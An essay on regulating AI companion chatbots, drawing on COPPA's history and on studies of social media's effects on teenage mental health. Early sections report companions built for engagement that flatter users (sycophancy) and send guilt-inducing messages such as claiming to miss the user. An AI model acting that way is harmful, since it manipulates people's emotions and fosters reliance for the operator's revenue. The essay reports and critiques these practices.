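# When to Regulate AI Companions: Lessons from the Social Media Record

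## AI companions and the problem of when to regulate

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over repeated conversations. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. Replika offers each user a single artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many written by other users. Other people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. As this use has spread among both teenagers and adults, governments have had to decide whether to restrict these products and how much evidence of harm to wait for first.

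*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines AI companions by how they are used, regardless of the designer's intent. Any AI system that provides companionship for a human counts, as long as it seems supportive and caring to the person using it. This definition makes lawmaking difficult because the same product can be a homework tool for one person and a confidant for another. A rule that covers only purpose-built apps misses much of this use, while a rule that covers every chatbot people confide in applies to most of the industry.

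Lawyers have not settled how to classify AI companions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, a July 2026 digest of legal scholarship, lists consumer products, online platforms, medical tools and relationships among the options. The classification partly determines when regulation happens. Carolyn Wheeler, a scholar in the digest, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to treat therapy chatbots as medical devices, which would require developers to meet safety and effectiveness standards, ordinarily before sale. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero prefers product liability, under which users sue over a defective design after it has harmed them.

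### How a companion keeps a relationship going

Modern AI companions run on large language models, software trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. A model alone has no fixed character and keeps no record of past conversations, so developers supply a character and a memory. They write a persona, which describes the character's name, manner and history, and the app places it before the conversation each time the model generates a reply. The app also stores facts about the user and inserts the relevant ones into the same text. To the user, the companion seems like a friend who has a steady temperament and remembers details such as a sister's name.

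The tone of the replies matters as much. Developers commonly tune models on people's ratings of sample answers, and people tend to rate warmth and agreement highly. As a result, the finished model leans towards telling users they are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Some companions also send messages that draw the user back. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, J. B. Branch's autumn 2025 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a companion may explain a slow reply by claiming to have been away, or apologise for nagging and say it missed the user. Branch argues that the motive is money, because attached users spend longer on the platform, see more advertising and are more likely to pay for a subscription that gives them more of the companion. These messages are an example of engagement-based design, which means choosing product features because they increase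 how long or how often people use a service. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

The relationship also has no natural end, whereas human friends move away, get bored or need sleep. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting an account or leaving it idle, as though they were abandoning someone. Designers could write an ending. Some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left, so their young owners didn't have to see them die. All this explains how attachment could form and why a company might want it, but not how often attachment does harm. Knox and colleagues offer their causal links as hypotheses for others to test, and Branch writes as an advocate of regulation.

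General assistants now have most of the same features as companion apps. Several store memories, nearly all are agreeable, and a user can create a persona by asking for one. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 28% had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Over a third (35%) said it agreed with them too much at times, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI. The pollsters recruited people who used models "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot", which may have left out some people who use only a companion app, but the gap between ChatGPT and Character.AI is too wide for that to explain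 much of it.

### How many people use them

Published estimates run from 4% to 72%, mostly because pollsters ask different questions of different people.

The narrowest figures for American adults come from the Pew Research Center. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. According to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

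Rainie and Husser's (2026) Elon University survey produced a much higher figure, 27% of adults who use the internet. They screened 4,031 people and counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Comparing single purposes removes most of the gap. A fifth of the 27% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, and about a third had used one to discuss their feelings, or about 9%. On these measures the two surveys give similar results, with roughly one American adult in ten using a chatbot for emotional support and one in twenty for company.

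Users in Elon's broader group are attached to their chatbots to varying degrees. Of these users, 31% called their chatbot a friend and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI.

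Figures for teenagers vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A Common Sense Media survey from earlier in 2025, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That is more than the 64% Pew found using any chatbot, so the 72% probably reflects a loose reading of "companion" and is a poor guide to how many teenagers have an artificial friend.

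Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (March 2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI in some form. Among those users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, though only 13% did so at least weekly. Of all the children, 5% would take such a problem to a chatbot first, compared with 56% who would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would go to a chatbot first.

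The best figure outside the United States comes from Gallup, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. A third of them used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of Australians but only 12% of Poles rated the relationship as high quality.

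The newest American data suggest that use is widespread but mostly shallow. Supreet Mann of Common Sense Media reports in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. None of these surveys measures emotional reliance, which means turning to a chatbot for support so much that it harms a person's wellbeing, relationships or obligations.

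Teenagers have adopted generative AI quickly, even compared with social media. By 2009, about three years after Facebook opened to the public and six after Myspace began, 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networking sites. Generative AI reached seven in ten teenagers less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Common Sense Media, which makes this comparison, cautions that the studies define "use" differently and cover different ages.

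### Collingridge's dilemma

Speed matters because of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must foresee the harm while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

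Little is known at first about a new product's effects because its early users are few and unusual, slow effects have not had time to appear, and the product keeps changing. Chatbot developers replace the underlying model so often that a careful study may describe a version that is no longer available.

The later loss of control comes from entrenchment, the growth of habits, revenue and political influence that makes a product harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. For most products these are companies, investors and workers, but for companions they may include the users a rule is meant to protect, who could lose a character they have bonded with. Knox and colleagues list this vulnerability, which they call product sunsetting, among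 the harmful traits of companions.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies and policies that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than try to solve the problem with better forecasting. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with later ideas about responsible and accountable innovation. Some philosophers deny that the problem is a true dilemma; *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* holds that one can do justice to both sides of it. The objection has some force, because knowledge and entrenchment both grow by degrees and entrenchment need not always grow faster. Which grows faster for a given product is an empirical question.

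### What counts as knowing the effects

In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI use might make children lonelier, lonely children might turn to AI, or something else, such as a change of school, might cause both. Common Sense Media says a single survey cannot show which explanation is right, and Gallup's researchers give the same warning about a similar finding, as Gault notes.

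In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who gets the product, or who gets it first. If a company opens an app in one region a year before another, for reasons unrelated to mental health, researchers can compare how wellbeing changes in the two places. The conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else important set the regions apart during that year.

A randomised trial removes the need for that assumption. Researchers assign people at random to use the product or not, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large those differences are likely to be. But trials are less realistic, because they tend to be short and to enrol willing adults, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign twelve-year-olds to a year of romantic chat.

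Causal evidence means a result from a trial or a comparable natural event, and it always concerns a particular comparison. Knox and colleagues define harm relative to two alternatives, having no companion and having a more responsibly designed one. A trial in which half the participants are asked to give up a chatbot tests the first comparison. It provides little evidence about whether a less clingy version would have been harmless, which legislators need to know if they want to regulate design.

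Researchers report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary, so that readers can compare results from different questionnaires. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

### Five dates and three levels of success

Five dates make it possible to check Collingridge's claim against the history of a particular product.

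- Launch is when the public could first use the product or the feature in dispute. For a general assistant these may be years apart, since people can start to use it as a companion only after it becomes good enough at conversation.
- The first documented warning is the earliest dated record in which someone with relevant knowledge, inside the company or outside it, described the specific harm. General unease does not count, because it greets almost every new medium.
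- The first causal evidence is the first trial or natural experiment to find that the product produced the harm.
- The first binding rule is when a legal duty took effect. Bills, unenforced promises and laws still waiting to start do not count.
- The first measurement of the rule's effect is the first study to compare what happened under the rule with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

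The gap between the second date and the third shows how long people suspected a harm without being able to demonstrate it. The dates may fall in a different order, and for a young product some may not exist yet.

A rule may change the product, change how people use it, or improve their wellbeing, and each kind of success needs its own evidence. Suppose a law bans companions from messaging users who have not opened the app. An inspector with a phone can check whether the messages have stopped. Finding out whether people then spend less time with the companion requires usage records or repeated surveys, and finding out whether they are happier requires causal evidence.

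Adopting an age limit does not guarantee that children will stay off a product, or that they will benefit from staying off. The companies behind the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13 in their terms, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. These figures do not show whether those children would be better off if the limit were effective.

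## The US children's privacy law of 1998

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the US federal law governing what companies may do with the personal data of children under 13. Congress passed it in October 1998, more than five years before Facebook existed, when children online mostly visited websites with games, clubs and prize draws.

The harm Congress had in mind was easy to observe. *Web of Deception*, a 1996 report by the Center for Media Education, a Washington advocacy group, described how websites used games and surveys to get names, addresses and family details from children. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, examined 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The complaint was about the collection itself,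 so counting the sites that did it was enough, without a trial or a natural experiment. A claim that a product makes children lonelier is much harder to establish. Congress passed the bill within months of the FTC's findings, as part of a large spending act.

According to the FTC's *COPPA* policy statement, the law covers commercial services directed to children under 13, and any other service whose operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's personal information. Congress left the details to the FTC, whose rule took effect on 21 April 2000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed against TikTok, lists the main duties. An operator must publish a clear privacy policy, notify parents directly, and obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's data. "Verifiable"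 means that the parent must do something a child would struggle to fake, such as returning a signed form, using a payment card or speaking to trained staff. Parents can ask to see the data and have the operator delete it. A site may not require a child to give more information than a game needs in order to play it, and it may not keep the information longer than necessary.

### Why the line fell at 13

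The first Senate version of the bill would also have given parents of teenagers up to 16 notice of data collection and a chance to stop it. Civil liberties groups objected that a 15-year-old should be able to look for sensitive information without a parent being notified, and Congress dropped the teenage provisions. In its guidance on the rule, the FTC explains the remaining age cutoff by saying that younger children are especially vulnerable to marketers and may not understand the risks of giving out information.

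The age of 13 began as a judgment about who can cope with a request for personal data, not about when a child is ready for social media. It took on that second meaning because of how companies responded to the law. boyd, Hargittai and colleagues explain in *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* that most general-purpose sites weighed the cost and technical difficulty of parental consent and chose to ban under-13s in their terms of service. Most companies then applied the ban worldwide, according to CBS News' *Many parents help kids lie to get on Facebook*. The minimum age of 13 in the terms of today's popular chatbots continues this practice. COPPA does not protect 13-year-olds.

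### How the knowledge test rewarded not asking

If a video app for a general audience asks for a birth date and a user enters one that makes her 11, the company knows she is a child and must either get a parent's verified consent or turn her away. If the app never asks, the company doesn't have that knowledge, and COPPA lets it collect the same data from her. A company that asks spends more and loses users, while one that doesn't ask faces no penalty unless a regulator can prove it knew she was a child anyway.

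Companies behaved much as one would expect from this. Instagram did not require new users to give their age until at least December 2019, nine years after it launched. The Justice Department alleged that until at least May 2022 TikTok let people skip its age question by logging in with an Instagram or Google account. Staff labelled these millions of accounts "age unknown". Until late 2020, a child who was refused or given a restricted version after entering a true birth date could start again with a false date.

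Proving knowledge was hard even when a company boasted about its child audience. According to the FTC's 2019 complaint against Google and YouTube, quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, YouTube told toy brands that it was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11. Meanwhile, it told the people who supplied its videos that no users were under 13. FTC officials said that in court they would still have had to prove the company knew which individual channels were for children.

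The test does constrain companies somewhat once a parent writes in. In 2018, according to the Justice Department, the employee responsible for child safety at TikTok complained about its policy of answering parents' deletion requests with a second form. If the parent did not reply, he wrote, "then we have actual knowledge of underage user and took no action!" The government alleged that the company kept this process until 2023. In a sample of about 1,700 children's accounts that had drawn complaints or deletion requests, about 30% were still active in November 2021, at least ten months after the last of those complaints. TikTok settled these allegations without admitting wrongdoing.

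### The rule changes of 2013 and 2025

Congress had left the details to the FTC, so the agency could update parts of the law without a new vote. Its 2013 revision addressed advertising technology that had developed since 2000. It added photos, videos, voice recordings, precise location and persistent identifiers to the list of personal information. A persistent identifier is a code, such as a cookie or a device number, that lets a company recognise the same user over time without knowing their name. After the change, an operator needed parental consent to track a child across the web for targeted advertising. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) treats covering advertising identifiers as one of the law's defining features.

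The FTC opened its next review in 2019 and finished it in January 2025. The amended rule took effect that June, with a compliance deadline of 22 April 2026. Operators now need separate consent from parents before they share a child's data with third parties for purposes such as advertising. Operators may not keep the data indefinitely. Personal information now includes biometric data such as face and voice templates. The FTC had also proposed to restrict push notifications that prompt children to return to an app. It left that restriction out of the final rule but said it remained concerned about such techniques.

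Neither revision changed the age threshold or the actual-knowledge test, which Congress had written into the statute. The commissioners could update the definition of data, but only Congress could remove companies' incentive not to ask users their age.

Age verification made the incentive worse. A service that scans a user's face or identity document to check whether the user is a child collects personal information before any parent has consented. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, calls this "somewhat paradoxical", since a tool meant to protect children could trigger COPPA's duties. In a policy statement of 25 February 2026, the FTC said it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect data solely to establish age, if they meet certain conditions. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, a service must use the data for nothing else,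 give clear notice, keep the data secure, make sure that outside vendors protect it, and choose a reasonably accurate method.

An officer of Yoti, which sells age checks, predicted that 2026 might be the year "the 'actual knowledge' paradox begins to unwind" (IAPP, *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, 2026). That seems optimistic. The FTC's statement lowers the legal risk of checking ages, but it does not require anyone to check, and a service that checks and finds children still takes on duties it could have avoided by not checking. The FTC plans to amend the rule on this point, and it can withdraw the statement in the meantime.

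### The penalties

For two decades the fines were small. In February 2019 Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, paid $5.7 million, the largest civil penalty the FTC had ever obtained in a children's privacy case (FTC, 2019). That was almost double the previous record, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). The court order that came with the penalty probably mattered more, because it required the company to delete the data of children under 13 and file sworn compliance reports for ten years.

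Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million that September, after a coalition of advocacy groups complained the year before. Collins points out in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some of the terms went further than COPPA. YouTube had to build a system for channel owners to label child-directed videos, and it then stopped personalisation on videos with that label. Channel owners could then be penalised for mislabelling their videos, and in 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million for failing to mark some of its videos as made for kids.

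In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay a COPPA penalty of $275 million. The order also required the company to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. COPPA has no rule about defaults, so the FTC used its general consumer protection powers and argued that the old default was an unfair practice.

The largest sum so far in a federal COPPA case is TikTok's, though the company may not have to pay all of it. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $300 million at once and another $100 million if a court ended the 2019 Musical.ly order (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million*). The Justice Department argued that TikTok's new American ownership made the order unnecessary. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that on 21 September Judge George Wu declined to end it on the department's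 request alone. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes the whole deal as rejected, but on the announced terms only the last $100 million depended on ending the order. If the order stands, it runs until 2029.

The order is worth arguing over because, while it is in force, a new violation is contempt of court. Without it, the government would have to start another lawsuit, and the last one took two years to settle.

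### Effects on products, use and wellbeing

COPPA did change products. Children's sites had to build consent systems or collect less data, general-purpose sites wrote age limits into their terms, and TikTok set up a restricted Kids Mode in which children can watch videos but cannot post or send messages. Some of these changes came very late. TikTok says it now asks every user's age and uses AI to scan profiles, captions and messages for signs of a child, and that human reviewers check what the AI flags. It also says it bans tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts. The company has not said how many it misses, so it is hard to tell how well this works.

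The clearest measurement of a product change and what followed it concerns YouTube, which in January 2020 switched off personalised advertising on videos made for children, along with features such as subscriber notifications and playlists. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied 5,066 leading American channels and, according to the working paper's summary, 1.8 million videos. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in other channels before and after January 2020 from the change in children's channels, and treats the remainder as the effect of the settlement.

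Children's channels produced 13% less content after the change, and their views fell by 20%. The share of original content fell by 11%, manual captioning by 27% and user ratings by 10%. Uploads and views both became more concentrated among the biggest channels. The method assumes that children's channels and the comparison group would otherwise have followed parallel trends. This is open to question, since the pandemic closed schools two months later and may have affected children's viewing differently. Some creators also moved from children's videos to general ones, which would raise the comparison group's output and cause the gap between the groups to overstate the loss.

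Even with those reservations, a fall of a fifth in viewing is substantial. It is also the closest COPPA has come to testing engagement-based design, because YouTube removed notifications and recommendations as well as targeted advertising. YouTube made these changes together, so the study cannot separate the effect of less prompting from the effect of creators earning less. Channel views also do not show what the children did instead. They may have gone outside, or watched general videos on which personalisation still worked.

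The evidence on the age limit is worse for the law. In 2011 boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Of the parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said their child had a Facebook account. Of those parents, 82% had known about the account when the child signed up, and 76% had helped create it. Among all the parents, 78% thought it could be acceptable for a child to break an age limit on an online service. Congress had wanted to put parents in charge, but Facebook gave them no way to consent, so many helped their children lie about their age. According to boyd and colleagues, COPPA undermines parents' ability to make choices and protect their children's data.

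The survey relies on what parents were willing to report, and it cannot show how many children would have joined without the ban. Some families surely obeyed it, but other figures point to widespread evasion. Consumer Reports estimated in the same year that Facebook had more than five million users under 13, according to NYU Tandon's *For Children, a Lie on Facebook Has Consequences, Study Finds*. In Europe, 31% of 10-year-olds and 55% of 12-year-olds told the EU Kids Online researchers that they used a social network. Little seems to have changed by 2020. According to the Justice Department, TikTok classified millions more American users as 14 or younger that year than there were 13- and 14-year-olds in the country.

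A false birth date also causes harm later. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will appear to be 18 when she is 15, and she will then lose any protections the service offers teenagers.

There is almost no evidence on how COPPA affected children's wellbeing. Neither boyd and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues measured whether children were safer or happier. The effect would be hard to study because the law began nationwide on a single day, leaving no region without it for comparison. It might be fairer to judge COPPA by its aim of protecting privacy. Children on services that follow the rule do have more privacy, but millions of children were on services that treated them as adults.

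### What a data rule left alone

COPPA regulates what a company collects from children but does little to regulate what the product then does to them. It doesn't cover endless feeds, visible like counts or messages timed to bring users back unless they involve children's data in a way the rule forbids. For example, the Justice Department alleged that until at least mid-2020 TikTok gave data from Kids Mode to Facebook and a marketing firm, partly to lure back children who had stopped using the app. The alleged offence was sharing the data without parental consent. COPPA would have allowed the campaign if parents had consented.

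The same gap exists for AI companions. COPPA would not forbid a company that has a parent's consent and handles data properly from offering an eight-year-old a chatbot that says it is lonely when he logs off. For a 13-year-old, the company would not even need the consent. The drafters can hardly be blamed for missing products that did not exist, but a rule aimed at the visible problem of 1998 did little about later ones.

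There is still a reasonable case for acting early. COPPA applied to any "online service", so it covered apps, games and video platforms without amendment, and the FTC could extend it to new kinds of data as they appeared. It also set minimum requirements that others could build on. State attorneys general can sue under it, and although it blocks inconsistent state laws, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that families could still bring state-law claims that matched its requirements. When most of the states sued Meta, their complaint included COPPA claims over the data of under-13s, alongside claims about addictive design that rested on other laws. The 1998 law thus gave them a violation to allege, but the claim also reflected the law's weakness, since much of it concerned Meta's reliance on self-reported ages.

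## Instagram and teenagers' mental health: how long the evidence took

Facebook began as a website for Harvard students in February 2004 and opened to the public in September 2006. Instagram, a photo-sharing app, launched in October 2010, and Facebook bought it in 2012. The parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Paediatricians were linking social media to teenage depression by 2011, but the first randomised trial to isolate Instagram's effect did not appear until April 2025, and it included only adults.

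Depression is much harder to attribute to a product than the data collection that led Congress to pass COPPA. Many teenagers become depressed for reasons unrelated to apps, so researchers had to estimate how many Instagram users would have become depressed anyway.

### Warnings and correlations

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a clinical report describing "Facebook depression" in young people who spent a lot of time on social networks. The report had little research behind it. In 2017 the Royal Society for Public Health, a British charity, asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 about five platforms, and respondents rated Instagram worst for mental health and wellbeing. That year Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said its creators had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". Haidt and Rausch (2026) quote the remark in *Social media is harming adolescents*,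 a World Happiness Report chapter that openly argues against the platforms.

The psychologist Jean Twenge brought the worry to a wide audience with her 2017 book *iGen*. Teenagers' mental health had begun to worsen in the early 2010s, around the time most of them got smartphones, and those who spent the most time on screens tended to be the least happy. The decline extended beyond the United States. Haidt and Rausch point out that the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with comparable figures. But other things changed in those years, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

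The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known reply in January 2019, using three large surveys covering 355,358 teenagers. Researchers with such data must choose which questions count as wellbeing, which count as technology use and what to adjust for, and the results depend on these choices. Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis with thousands of defensible combinations of choices. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing between teenagers, and eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong a negative association with wellbeing.

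Haidt and Rausch object that this kind of analysis combines television with Instagram, boys with girls, and general contentment with depression. A reanalysis of the same three surveys, limited to girls, social media and symptoms such as depression and anxiety, found much stronger associations. They make a similar complaint about a 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing. According to Haidt and Rausch, the same review found correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

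Even a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. Yet in a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to have depression as girls who used it for less than one. Both figures can describe the same teenagers because the percentage covers everyone, including the many moderate users whose moods depend mostly on other things, while the ratio compares the heaviest users with the lightest. Much of the dispute over whether the link was "too small" to matter was about which summary to use.

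Neither summary shows what caused what. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used data from a very large trial to check what the usual non-experimental methods would have found for the same people. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This was true of both one-off comparisons between users and methods that followed the same users over time. Most of the thousands of studies in the literature use methods like these.

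### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Before Facebook opened to the public, it admitted American colleges a few at a time, and students needed a college email address to join. This gave economists a natural experiment. For *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when 775 colleges got access, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

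The study uses a difference-in-differences design, like the one used for YouTube's children's channels. It compares the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had stayed the same. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This corresponds to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

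The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. In that group, diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use also rose. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or belonged to no fraternity or sorority did worse than others. After Facebook arrived, students also thought their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that the site made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with those of others.

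The colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students had worse mental health to begin with, so the researchers needed to check the assumption of parallel trends. They tested whether trends diverged before Facebook arrived, tried several alternative estimators, and compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time. The survey never asked who used Facebook, but this matters less because about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

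This is probably the best evidence of its kind, and it came out 18 years after the events began. It also concerns college students, who were mostly a few years older than the teenagers at the centre of the public debate.

### Paying people to log off

Allcott and colleagues list seven previous trials with at least a week's abstention. In the earliest, from 2016, Morten Tromholt found that people who quit Facebook for a week reported greater wellbeing. By the definition of causal evidence used here, that is the first such evidence for Facebook, 12 years after its launch. Three of the seven trials were small, with about 150 participants or fewer, and the estimates across all seven ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations.

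Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a larger trial before the 2018 US midterm elections, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid some of the 1,637 participants to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with the others, who kept it. Deactivating improved wellbeing by about 0.09 SD. People who deactivated spent some of the freed time with friends and family and some watching television alone. They also used Facebook much less after the payments stopped, which is evidence against the idea that everyone's use reflects what they want.

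The 2025 study is about 20 times larger. In autumn 2020, the researchers worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all aged 18 or over and spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week only. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, so a general belief that quitting is good for you should have affected both groups.

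Before and after the experiment, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 SD relative to the control group, and those who stayed off Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes, most of them political, that the researchers had planned to examine. Women aged 18 to 24 improved most from leaving Instagram, by 0.111 SD, and no other group's improvement was distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result is tentative and needs further study.

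Phone records showed that all the time freed from Instagram, and about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, went to other apps such as TikTok and YouTube. This complicates the result, because the Instagram trial compares Instagram with other apps. It provides no evidence on what happens when a young person spends that time with friends instead.

### What a few hundredths of a standard deviation mean

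For one person, an effect of 0.06 SD is very small. It would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues calculated that the average change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A typical psychological treatment improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD, over four times as much as leaving Facebook did.

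The same effect can matter in a large population. At a college with 10,000 students, the 2-percentage-point rise that Braghieri and colleagues estimated would mean 2,700 depressed students instead of 2,500. No student could tell whether they were one of the extra 200, but a health official responsible for millions of students would reasonably want to know about that increase.

Estimates for whole populations depend heavily on the effect size used. Haidt and Rausch use 0.22 SD, from a pooled analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, and calculate that if young adults reduced their social media use for two weeks, clinical depression would fall by about a third. With 0.060 SD, the same calculation gives a fall of about a tenth. The 0.22 figure rests on many small trials, which in this field have tended to report larger effects. A fall of a tenth would still be a public health success, but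 it is a much weaker basis for blaming social media for most of the rise in teenage depression.

### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta was also studying these questions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories drawn from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. In one study covering six countries, about a third of teenage girls with body image issues said Instagram made the issues worse, and 22% said it improved them. Meta's researchers also wrote, based on open-ended discussions, that "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression". In a survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users.

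Facebook released some of the research itself later that month and said it was "simply not accurate" that the work showed Instagram to be toxic for teenagers, according to The Verge's *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. The company pointed out that the body image question went only to girls who already had the problem, and that on 11 other issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair point about the headline figure. The surveys recorded what users believed caused their feelings, which is not causal evidence, but they do count as a warning from inside the company.

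From November 2019 Meta also tested a design change, Project Daisy, which made the number of likes on posts less visible. The Shorenstein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, says the project aimed to ease teenagers' stress about likes, and that internal documents suggest Meta also wanted to improve its reputation. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees later told Mark Zuckerberg that overall measures of wellbeing had not changed. In 2021 Instagram made hiding the counts optional. Legislators considering design rules would most want evidence from trials like this, in which everyone keeps the product but some people get a different version, but outsiders could not have run this one.

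The most contested study became public in November 2025, when lawyers for American school districts filed documents obtained from Meta in a lawsuit. According to the plaintiffs' account in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the work, published nothing and, according to the filing, told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of tobacco companies.

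Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Fast Company reports that he attributed the result to "expectation effects", meaning that people who expect to feel better without Facebook will say that they do. This is a real problem, because participants know when they have quit Facebook. To reduce it, the big trial that Meta helped to run that same autumn paid its control group to take a week off. The filings quoted Meta's documents without publishing them, and the reports gave neither the size of the effect nor the number of participants.

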